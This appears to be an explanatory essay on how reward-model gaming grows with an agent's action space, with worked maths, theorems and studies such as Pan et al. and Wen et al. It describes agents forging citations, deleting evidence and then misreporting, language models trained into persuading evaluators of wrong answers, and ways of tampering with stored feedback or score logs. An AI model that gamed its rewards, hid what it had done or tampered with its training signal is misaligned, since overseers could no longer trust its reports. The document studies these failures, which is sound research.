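# Reward-model gaming as an agent's action space grows

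## How an agent learns from a reward model, and how it can game it

Developers often want an AI system to do something that no formula captures, such as writing a helpful report. So they ask people to judge many examples and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. These predictions are the score that the system learns to raise. Reward-model gaming is a training failure in which the system finds behaviour that earns a high score but that people would reject if they understood what it had done.

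How often an agent games its reward model may depend on how much the agent can do. An agent that writes freely, edits files and runs other software has many more ways to get an undeserved score than one that chooses from a short list of actions.

### Agents, actions and trajectories

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a series of steps. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's policy is the rule that turns all its past actions and observations into probabilities for the next action. The policy is usually a neural network,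 and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

The action space is everything the agent can do at a step, such as the joystick moves in a video game, the words a language model can write next, or the tools an office program can call. One attempt at a task is an episode, and the full sequence of observations and actions in it is a trajectory. Choices multiply over an episode, so an agent with ten options at each of five steps can produce 100,000 different sequences of actions. The kind of action also matters. Leike and colleagues point out that a single robot arm is more constrained than an agent that works on the internet through a web browser.

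### From people's comparisons to a score

A designer can use a video game's points as the reward, but an office report comes with no score. A person could score every attempt, but reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than is practical for a person to watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, addressed this by learning the reward from a modest number of human comparisons. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit that work with popularising the standard form of the method, known as RLHF.

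Three processes run side by side in the 2017 system. In the first, the agent acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the software shows a person pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The third fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the agent continues training against the updated model. The experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of the raters' time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Needing so little feedback makes the method practical, but it also leaves room for gaming, because the predicted reward shapes a great deal of behaviour that nobody looks at.

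For text, the reward model is commonly a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. To connect such numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from contests between pairs:

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

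Here r(A) is the reward model's score for behaviour A. For a video clip, r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. Suppose the reward model scores report A at 2.0 and report B at 0.5. Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82%.

Fitting compares these predictions with what people chose. The loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.20, and fitting moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.70, and fitting moves the scores closer together by a much larger amount. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 82% to 79% and keep every prediction below 95%.

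The formula uses only the difference between the scores, much as the gap in Elo points between two chess players predicts who will win. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would therefore fit the data equally well. A more serious problem is that the comparisons constrain scores only for the kinds of behaviour that people compared. The score for a report unlike any of those is an extrapolation and can be high for no good reason.

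Developers can use a reward model to train a policy or to select among its outputs. In training, reinforcement learning changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable, usually with a KL penalty that discourages the policy from moving too far from a reference policy. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy. The system draws n answers to the same question and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares the textbook's main title, describes this as a search for a high-reward output and notes that a larger n gives a better chance of a strong answer but may also make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. The search budget is the number of behaviours that training or selection tries, as distinct from the number that exist.

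Programmed checks have taken over some of this work in mathematics and coding, where software can verify an answer, but learned reward models are still used for open-ended tasks, where it can't. *RRC* (2026), a study of how to build rewards from rankings, trained its reward models on 40,500 labelled preference examples for such tasks.

### An office assistant in three versions

In a hypothetical example, a small firm has an assistant that answers questions about a folder of documents. A manager asks it how much notice the firm must give to end its cleaning contract. The notice period in the original contract is 30 days, but a later amendment in the same folder changed it to 90 days, which is the correct answer.

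The developers trained the reward model on people's comparisons of final reports. Each rater read two reports side by side for about a minute and chose the better one without opening the folder. Raters tended to prefer reports that were clear, suitably cautious and backed by a precise citation, and the reward model learned to score such reports highly.

Version A of the assistant picks one of ten canned answers. One reads: "The documents give no clear figure. Please consult a lawyer before acting." Raters often preferred this answer to a wrong number, so it scores well. But the folder does give a clear figure, so here the answer is a false positive, a behaviour that the reward model scores highly but an informed person would reject. With only ten answers, a developer could find this mistake in an afternoon by reading them all.

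Version B writes free text, so it can quote the contract as saying "clause 14.2 allows either party to leave on 30 days' notice" when the contract has no clause 14.2. The invented citation looks like what raters rewarded. Version A could not have made this mistake, because none of its canned answers contained anything like it. Anyone who opened the contract would still catch the error.

Version C can also edit files and run tools. It finds that the contract and the amendment disagree, deletes the amendment, and reports that every document in the folder gives 30 days. That is true after the deletion, so even a careful rater who checked the report against the documents would find it well supported. Only someone who knew about the deletion, which the report does not mention, would object.

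Real tool-using systems have milder forms of the same problem. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a set of paired trajectories to test reward models on such agents. They explain that an evaluator who reads only the final response can miss that a fluent answer contradicts what a tool returned. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), which studies agents that search documents and the web, notes that the tools let a policy influence the information sources its reward comes from.

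### Gaming, tampering and welcome surprises

Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" for several different behaviours. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places padded answers, fabricated reasoning, manipulation of a judge and the rewriting of software tests on a single four-level scale. The scale helps trace how exploits escalate, but it is a poor guide to remedies because these behaviours need different ones.

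Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function while the system that computes the reward works as its designers intended. Their example is an agent in an Atari game that drove up the score from a frozen reward model while its actual game score collapsed. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the system itself. It might alter the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model receives, the code that runs it or the memory that stores its output. A more accurate reward model would in principle prevent gaming but would do little to prevent tampering. To prevent tampering, developers have to protect the software, the hardware and the stored feedback.

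Version C would be tampering if it opened the file of raters' comparisons and reversed the unfavorable ones, or wrote its own number into the score log. Deleting the amendment is gaming, because the reward model still receives the genuine report and scores it in the normal way, but too highly. If the developers later gave the reward model the folder to read as well, the same deletion would change the observation the score is based on, and it would count as tampering on Leike and colleagues' list.

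Exploiting a hand-written score differs from exploiting a reward model trained on human judgements. In one boat game, an agent learned to go round in circles hitting the same target because the game gave points for hits. That flaw was in a rule that a designer could read and rewrite. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that rewards learned from human feedback help to avoid the most obvious mistakes of this sort but can still lead to reward hacking, even in simple environments. A learned model's errors are harder to locate because they are in its fitted parameters rather than in a line of code, though training on new comparisons can correct them. Much of the direct evidence on larger action spaces comes from hand-written scores and programmed tests, so the results may not hold for learned reward models.

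Finally, some unexpected behaviour deserves its high score. In a match of Go, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. Similarly, Version C might write a short script that lists the notice period of every contract in the folder, with a link to each clause. The report would deserve a high score even though no rater had seen one like it. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot be the test of gaming, because a filter that blocked every unfamiliar report would reject this one as well as the one with the forged clause.

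### Why a hurried rater's approval is not enough

The test is what people would say of a behaviour if they saw and understood everything it did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has an early version of this test, in which a hypothetical cleaning robot is judged by how happy the user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training relies on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy when they see the office.

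The raters of 2017 answered the average query in three to five seconds. That may be enough time to judge a two-second clip of a simulated robot, but it is far too little for a report on a folder of contracts. A survey by Casper and colleagues lists ordinary reasons why raters make mistakes, such as short time limits, fading attention and payment per example, which rewards hurried work. Even with unlimited time, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors in an experiment the survey cites. No panel of raters fully meets the standard of informed judgement, so experimenters have to approximate it, usually with tasks whose answers they already know.

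*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what is correct, what people approve of within a few minutes, and the automatic score used to train the model. In the main experiment, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes, with access to the passage, to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the language model against a learned reward model and compared the evaluators' decisions before and after training.

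Training raised evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but barely changed how often the answers were correct. Approval rose more on questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training. With a reward model fitted to judgements of the same task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. With one fitted to general chatbot preferences, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The language model had invented evidence even before training, sometimes nonsensically, but its inventions were more persuasive afterwards. One evaluator who was shown made-up figures commented that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

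Carelessness explains little of this, since the evaluators earned more for correct decisions and used their full three minutes in both conditions. The rise also occurred even though the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. A parallel experiment on programming found a similar rise, from 29.6% to 47.9%, but its training score came from two simple software tests, so it belongs with the evidence on programmed scores. The trained models were all small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones.

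The office assistant's reward model could predict the one-minute raters' judgments perfectly and still give the forged clause a high score, because the raters would have approved it.

### The claim under examination

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also contains an early form of the claim that giving an agent more freedom makes gaming worse. It argues that a viable hack becomes more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex, just as a bug becomes more likely as a program grows more complex. The paper offered no measurement to support this analogy. The claim combines three claims, each of which can be true or false separately.

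Version C can do everything version B can, and it can also delete files. If the reward model stays the same, version C has at least as many ways to earn an undeserved high score (a false positive) as version B, and may have more. It may also have more ways to behave well, since the tools that delete an amendment can also find one.

With more actions available, the worst false positives may score higher. Suppose version A's evasive answer scores 1.0, an honest report of the 90-day term scores 1.5 and the forged clause scores 2.0. If the evasive answer is the only false positive available, a search for the highest score still selects the honest report. Once the agent can forge the clause, the search selects the forgery instead.

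Training may reach false positives more easily, but their existence alone does not show that it will. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a mathematical treatment of when a proxy can mislead, stresses that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. An agent has to stumble on a loophole before training can reinforce its use. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) states that when a policy learns from a language-model judge, a flaw is reinforced only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Version C could have a file editor throughout training and never delete an amendment, if its starting policy almost never tries to delete anything.

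## Why more possible behaviours mean more room for error

When developers give an agent a new tool and leave its reward model unchanged, the highest score the agent can get either stays the same or goes up, because the agent can always ignore the tool. But the behaviour with the highest score may not improve. Whether it gets worse depends on how widely training searches the possible behaviours, how often the reward model makes large mistakes, and whether it makes those mistakes when scoring bad behaviour.

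### What a new action changes

Let S be the set of behaviours that the agent can produce without the tool, and S′ the larger set that it can produce with it. Write R for a behaviour's score and Q for its true quality, meaning the value that informed human judgement would give it. Because S′ contains everything in S,

highest R in S′ ≥ highest R in S

The same holds for Q, so the best available behaviour is at least as good as before. But optimisation selects behaviours by R. Suppose the top-scoring behaviour in S has a score of 5 and a quality of 4, and the tool adds one behaviour with a score of 6. If the new behaviour's quality is 7, the tool has helped. If its quality is 1, complete optimisation now selects it over the behaviour with a quality of 4, which is still available.

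A new false positive does this kind of harm only if it scores higher than every honest option, as the office assistant's forged clause did and its evasive answer did not. Counting new false positives therefore overstates the danger from complete optimisation, though a search that stops early may still settle on one that scores below the best honest option.

The action space also determines which of the reward model's mistakes the agent can trigger. Researchers trying to fool a neural network can usually feed it any input they like, but an agent has to produce that input by acting in its environment, as Leike and colleagues point out. For example, a reward model that watches a cleaning robot through a camera might give an absurdly high score to a certain pattern of coloured dots. That mistake does no harm while the robot has only a broom, but a robot with paint could make the pattern and get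 the high score.

None of this predicts which behaviours the agent will learn. A bigger action space can slow learning, so after the same amount of training the agent may score lower than it would with a smaller one. The inequality also stops applying once developers retrain the reward model, because retraining changes the scores of old behaviours.

### Picking the best of many

Even a reward model with no loopholes tends to overstate the quality of its top-ranked behaviour, because a very high score usually takes some luck as well as some quality. In a simple model of this effect, a system tries K behaviours and keeps the one with the highest score, where

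score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum, the score, has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of K standard normal draws is on average 1.54 for K = 10, 2.51 for K = 100 and 3.24 for K = 1,000, so the expected winning score is √2 times these numbers. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. Expected quality and expected overstatement are therefore each 1.09 at K = 10, 1.77 at K = 100 and 2.29 at K = 1,000.

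At K = 1,000, the winner scores about 4.6 but has a true quality of about 2.3. A developer who trusted the score would think the behaviour was about twice as good as it is, but would still have been right to search so widely. A noisier reward model slows the improvement without reversing it. If error is three times as spread out as quality, expected quality at K = 1,000 is about 1.0, which is still better than the 0 expected from a random pick. So ordinary error of this kind can't explain why more optimisation sometimes makes behaviour worse.

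### Adding a rare, large mistake

Now suppose that one behaviour in 10,000 is a false positive with a score of 8 and a quality of −2, and the rest are as before. Fewer than one ordinary behaviour in 100 million scores as high as 8, so a search that includes a false positive almost always selects it.

| Behaviours tried (K) | Expected quality, ordinary errors only | Chance of meeting a false positive | Expected quality with false positives | Expected score with false positives |
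|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1% | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | −0.3 | 7.1 |

At K = 10,000 tries, the search has a 37% chance of selecting an ordinary winner, with an average quality of 2.72, and a 63% chance of selecting a false positive, with a quality of −2, so expected quality is about −0.3. Expected quality peaks at around 500 tries. After that, the score keeps rising while quality falls, and by K = 100,000 the search nearly always selects a false positive. The same reward model can therefore work well for a small search and badly for a large one. Combining it with other reward models would help only if they did not share its mistake.

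New actions can cause the same collapse with no change in the size of the search. Keep K at 10,000 and suppose that only one behaviour in a million is a false positive. The chance of meeting one is then 1%, and expected quality is about 2.7. If new tools raise the share to one in 10,000, the chance goes up to 63% and expected quality drops to −0.3. In general the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^K

where p is the share of false positives. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p times K, so making false positives 100 times as common raises the chance of meeting one by as much as searching 100 times as widely.

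New actions can also lower the share of behaviours that are false positives, so a larger action space does not always mean more gaming. Suppose an agent can produce a million behaviours, of which 100 are false positives, and a new tool brings the total to 100 million without adding any false positives. The share falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and the chance of finding at least one false positive in 10,000 random tries falls from 63% to 1%.

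The protection is limited, though, because the 100 false positives still exist and a complete search would end at one of them. Real agents also don't try behaviours uniformly at random, so the share of false positives among all conceivable behaviours matters less than how often the starting policy produces one. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so a single early false positive can lead to many more.

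### How quickly large mistakes become rare

In the example, all the dangerous errors were the same size. Real reward models make errors of many sizes, and the effect of a wide search depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Under a normal distribution, an error of at least ten standard deviations is more than 10^16 times rarer than one of at least five. Under a power law in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls as 1/x³, doubling the size makes an error only eight times rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does under this power law. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

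El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed how errors in a measure affect selection. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the measure as the true goal plus an independent error, and keep only the candidates with the highest measured values. With normally distributed errors, the average true value of those candidates rises steadily as selection tightens. With a bounded goal and power-law errors, it rises at first, then drops sharply back to the average across all candidates. In this second case, the highest measured values are nearly all error, so a candidate's true value hardly affects whether it is selected.

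For cases like this they give a rough rule about how selective it is safe to be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 across all candidates, keeping fewer than the top 14% can already be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A reward model's scores could therefore match people's judgements almost perfectly on typical behaviour and still be a poor guide at the extreme scores that training selects for. This depends on how the tails of the goal and the error compare. If the goal has a much heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the top.

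*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for reward models. If quality has no upper limit, and the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, expected quality grows without bound as the required score rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality returns to its starting average.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 short texts looked roughly normal, and an automated search for high-scoring text found only modest gains. Both results suggest light tails, but a sample of 16,000 has about a 98% chance of missing a one-in-a-million false positive. The texts also came from a chat model, so the results don't show how a reward model would score an agent that can use tools.

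When errors are independent of quality, heavy tails can at worst cancel the benefit of selection. The one-in-10,000 example ended below zero, worse than a random pick, because all its large errors belonged to bad behaviours. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this kind of dependence can make the outcome arbitrarily bad, even if errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, as long as the worst behaviours have the heaviest-tailed errors.

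Optimisation can also fail with light-tailed errors if the errors depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model makes normally distributed errors on middling behaviours, with quality between −1 and 1, and no errors on anything else. A very high score then most likely comes from a middling behaviour with a large error in its favour, so expected quality stops improving. They put its limit at 0, whereas a direct calculation gives 1, but it is bounded either way. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence, and in one of its cases, where large errors go with low quality, a lighter error tail makes quality fall faster. So tail weight alone is not enough to predict how optimisation will affect quality.

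When an agent can act on the evidence about its own work, the error in its score can plausibly depend on the quality of that work. When the office assistant deleted the amendment, the same act raised its score and made its answer worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate how large the problem can be by simulating a recommendation algorithm whose measure of success underestimated how addicted users would become to the content. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure had a 0.8 correlation with users' true satisfaction. But the setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539.

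### Qualities that the score leaves out

A reward model may also leave out something that people care about, perhaps because raters never saw it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world where the attributes people value compete for limited resources and the agent's proxy covers only some of them. In the main example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

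Suppose, for illustration, that no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each. The proxy is then 2 and true utility is 16. Shifting resources until all four attributes are at 5 raises the proxy to 10 and utility to 20, so the proxy is a good guide at first. Shifting further, until revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two fall to 1, raises the proxy to 14 but lowers utility to 16. The proxy peaks with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, where utility is 14.1, less than at the start.

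Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when every incomplete proxy in their model eventually leads to arbitrarily large losses of true utility. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The theorem assumes that optimisation continues indefinitely. It doesn't predict when the losses begin, and a training run of ordinary length might stop near the peak of true utility.

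The result also depends on the agent being able to affect attributes the proxy omits. The paper shows that if the agent has to hold every omitted attribute constant, a proxy that values the remaining attributes correctly is safe, because any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A recommender that cannot affect community well-being can therefore do no damage by ignoring it, but a new action that does affect it removes this protection. In practice the omitted attributes are numerous and mostly unknown, so holding them all constant is hard. The paper also proposes that people revise the proxy as they watch the results, so that it always covers whatever matters most at that point.

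*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which a catastrophic proxy can still exist. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, the state with the highest proxy value is the one that people value least. Weak optimisation shifts probability among the states, but strong optimisation puts nearly all of it on that state.

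### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if some policy A has a higher expected proxy reward than some policy B but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is safe however training proceeds, because raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. If the robot can't get into the kitchen, the proxy is safe. It correctly ranks cleaning both of the other rooms above cleaning either one, and its only ranking error is to treat the attic and bedroom as equal. Once the robot can enter the kitchen, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which earns 2 and is worth 2.5, above cleaning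 only the kitchen, which earns 1 and is worth 3. As long as the rewards stay fixed, new actions can create such reversals but never remove one, because every pair of old policies is still available.

The robot may still behave well. If it maximises this proxy completely, it cleans all three rooms, which is also the best outcome by the true reward.

A proxy is safe if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and this standard is much harder to meet when the robot can act at random. Suppose cleaning any of the three rooms has a true reward of 1, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This proxy is safe if the robot must either always or never clean each room. If it can also act at random, compare two policies. Policy A always cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Policy B always cleans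 the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching from B to A raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is no longer safe.

The paper proves that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Random choice lets a policy adjust these frequencies by tiny amounts. If the proxy and the true reward disagree even slightly about how much of one thing to give up for another, some small adjustment raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies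 are considered, because small adjustments are still possible.

The paper proves a more encouraging result for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Because there are gaps between these policies, any true reward has at least one safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, to exclude the unusual case where the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. The theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, so a reward model trained on human comparisons may still not be one.

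The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. An agent that trains inside an inaccurate world model can learn plans that work only in the simulation. The result covers any two ways of valuing policies, whether they differ in their rewards or in their predictions of actions' effects. If the set of policies is large enough to allow small changes in every direction, the two valuations must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial. If a small change to some policy improves it by one valuation and worsens it by the other, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. If no policy has such a change, the two rankings are the same or one valuation is trivial. The guarantee for finite sets does not carry over to world models.

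A looser standard that tolerates small conflicts gives a more useful result. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the world model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, and the agent in effect plans H steps ahead. Then the two valuations can't rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than about δH². With δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10 when H is 10, and 10 out of a possible 100 when H is 100. Longer plans therefore leave more room for error, although this bound covers only mistakes about consequences, not mistakes in a reward model.

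Both impossibility theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and both count a tiny reversal as a failure. Neither addresses how likely training is to move from policy B to policy A. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* notes that some reversals hardly matter. An agent learning to wash dishes will not find a solution to climate change, so it doesn't matter that the proxy would undervalue one. The paper treats simple behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as a greater concern. Such behaviour could appear early in training and lead developers to trust the proxy, and further optimisation would then replace that behaviour with something worse.

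### Whether a better reward model is enough

Leike and colleagues hold that improving the reward model can in principle solve reward gaming. They argue that if good behaviour is possible at all, a suitable reward function must exist, since the best policy would behave well under a function that rewards only the histories in which the agent behaves as people want. But this assumes that something can already recognise good behaviour in every case, which is the hard part. Leike and colleagues accept that a real reward model also needs enough capacity, a feasible amount of data and the right kind of generalisation, and they call gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. The successes they cite are in grid mazes, Atari games and simulated motor control, where agents can do much less than one that uses software tools.

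*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* is more cautious. Because learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, it recommends using them to train policies in a controlled setting and validating each policy before deployment, rather than treating the reward as safe to optimise. This is logically compatible with what Leike and colleagues say, since a perfect reward function would rank all policies correctly and so escape the theorem. They differ on how much to trust an imperfect one. The paper acknowledges that its definition is arguably too strict, which weakens its conclusion, and notes that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, at least up to 2022.

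A more pessimistic argument is that repairs can't keep up with growing action spaces. Developers tend to fix a reward model after they discover an exploit. More tools and longer tasks multiply the possible exploits, and more powerful training searches them more thoroughly. The agent can easily get a new score for every attempt, while the reward model learns what people want from a limited supply of human judgements. In the earlier example, removing nine in ten of the false positives cuts the chance of finding at least one in 10,000 tries from 63% to 9.5%, but making ten times as many tries brings it back to 63%.

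This argument is weaker if one repair can fix many exploits. A reward model generalises from its training data, so a few dozen comparisons that penalise deleting a source document might lower the score of such deletions in every folder. If exploits fall into a few families, repairs could keep up even as the number of behaviours grows quickly, but they would fall behind if each new tool brought several unrelated families. Which case holds depends on the particular tools and reward model, so it can't be determined from the theorems alone.

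The main reason for optimism is that judging a behaviour is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed route is quick. They note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging the answer can be as hard as working it out, and they suggest asking for an explanation as well. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is a reason for caution about explanations, because their evaluators saw an argument for each answer and training the model still made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

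Even where judging is easier, it may not be reliable enough. A program that checks round trips can be right every time, whereas a reward model only estimates what people would say. The program also checks the whole route, while the office assistant's reward model is given only the final report. In the numerical example, the reward model makes a large mistake on one behaviour in 10,000. That error rate would be excellent for most purposes, but a search over 10,000 behaviours still ends at one of those mistakes more often than not.

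## Deciding what the agent may do

Before training begins, a developer who expects new tools to bring new exploits can limit what the agent may do. The developer can usually allow some actions while ruling out others. An action space can grow when the agent gets finer control over something, may write its answers in any form, works on longer tasks, or gains tools that read and change files. Researchers have measured gaming in each case, mostly with hand-written scores or programmed tests, though one study of answer formats used a learned reward model.

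### Finer control

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of how gaming changes as agents become more capable. Its agents were neural networks trained from scratch in simulators, which are very different from a language model with a file editor. But the study varied the agents' abilities one at a time and kept the reward formula fixed, which makes it easier to see what each ability changed.

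The researchers used four simulated environments. In traffic control, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In a model of the COVID-19 epidemic with data from Austin, Texas, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules each day. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane along a river, with eighteen possible moves. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies by hand and paired each with a formula for the true reward. They trained agents on the proxy and then evaluated those agents on the true reward.

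The main experiment varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
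| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of game score | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and under four of those it fell suddenly, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. A sudden fall gives little warning, so Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compare an agent with a trusted one. The proxies were at least plausible stand-ins for the true reward. Of those the researchers checked for correlation with it, only average speed correlated negatively.

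That proxy produced the most striking switch, on a highway that cars join from a slip road. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road. The cars on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to brake, so average speed rose. Average commuting time also rose, because the stopped cars made no progress. The agents with small networks had the same actions and could have stopped their cars too, but only those with larger networks learned to do it.

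The number of actions was a poor guide to where gaming appeared. The COVID-19 agent had three actions and still gamed the proxy that left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules before there were clear signs of infection, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low but could have caused public unrest. The Riverraid agent had eighteen actions, and larger networks did not lower its true reward, which was the ordinary game score. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so they did better on both the proxy and the true reward. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without shooting.

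Whether two of the five falls count as gaming depends on who is judging. Some people would welcome early restrictions in an epidemic. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. A doctor might prefer the safer treatment regardless of cost and would not call it gaming.

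Pan and colleagues varied the action space itself in a smaller traffic experiment, keeping the network size fixed. The agent outputs an acceleration, which can be any real number, and the software rounded it to the nearest multiple of a number ε. If accelerations ran from −1 to 1, for example, the agent would have five settings with ε = 0.5 and 21 with ε = 0.1. Over ten steps, it would have about 10 million possible sequences with ε = 0.5 and about 17 trillion with ε = 0.1. Every multiple of 0.5 is also a multiple of 0.1, so the agent with ε = 0.1 can do everything the agent with ε = 0.5 can.

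As ε became smaller, giving the traffic agent finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. A developer who watched only the proxy would have seen no sign of trouble. This differs from the case of the office assistant, whose forged clause won because it scored higher than any honest report.

The result supports the claim that more actions can make gaming worse, but only in one simulator with a hand-written reward. Rounding may also have helped for a reason that has little to do with loopholes, because it turns small accelerations into zero and the designers' goal included low acceleration.

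The researchers also varied what the agent could observe. In the COVID-19 simulator, testing more of the population gave the agent better information about infections, but its proxy reward stayed similar and its true reward fell slightly. Only the agent received the extra information, and its reward formula stayed the same. Longer training could also lower the true reward. The Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement looked safe across network sizes, but the true reward rose and then fell as training continued.

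### Freer answers

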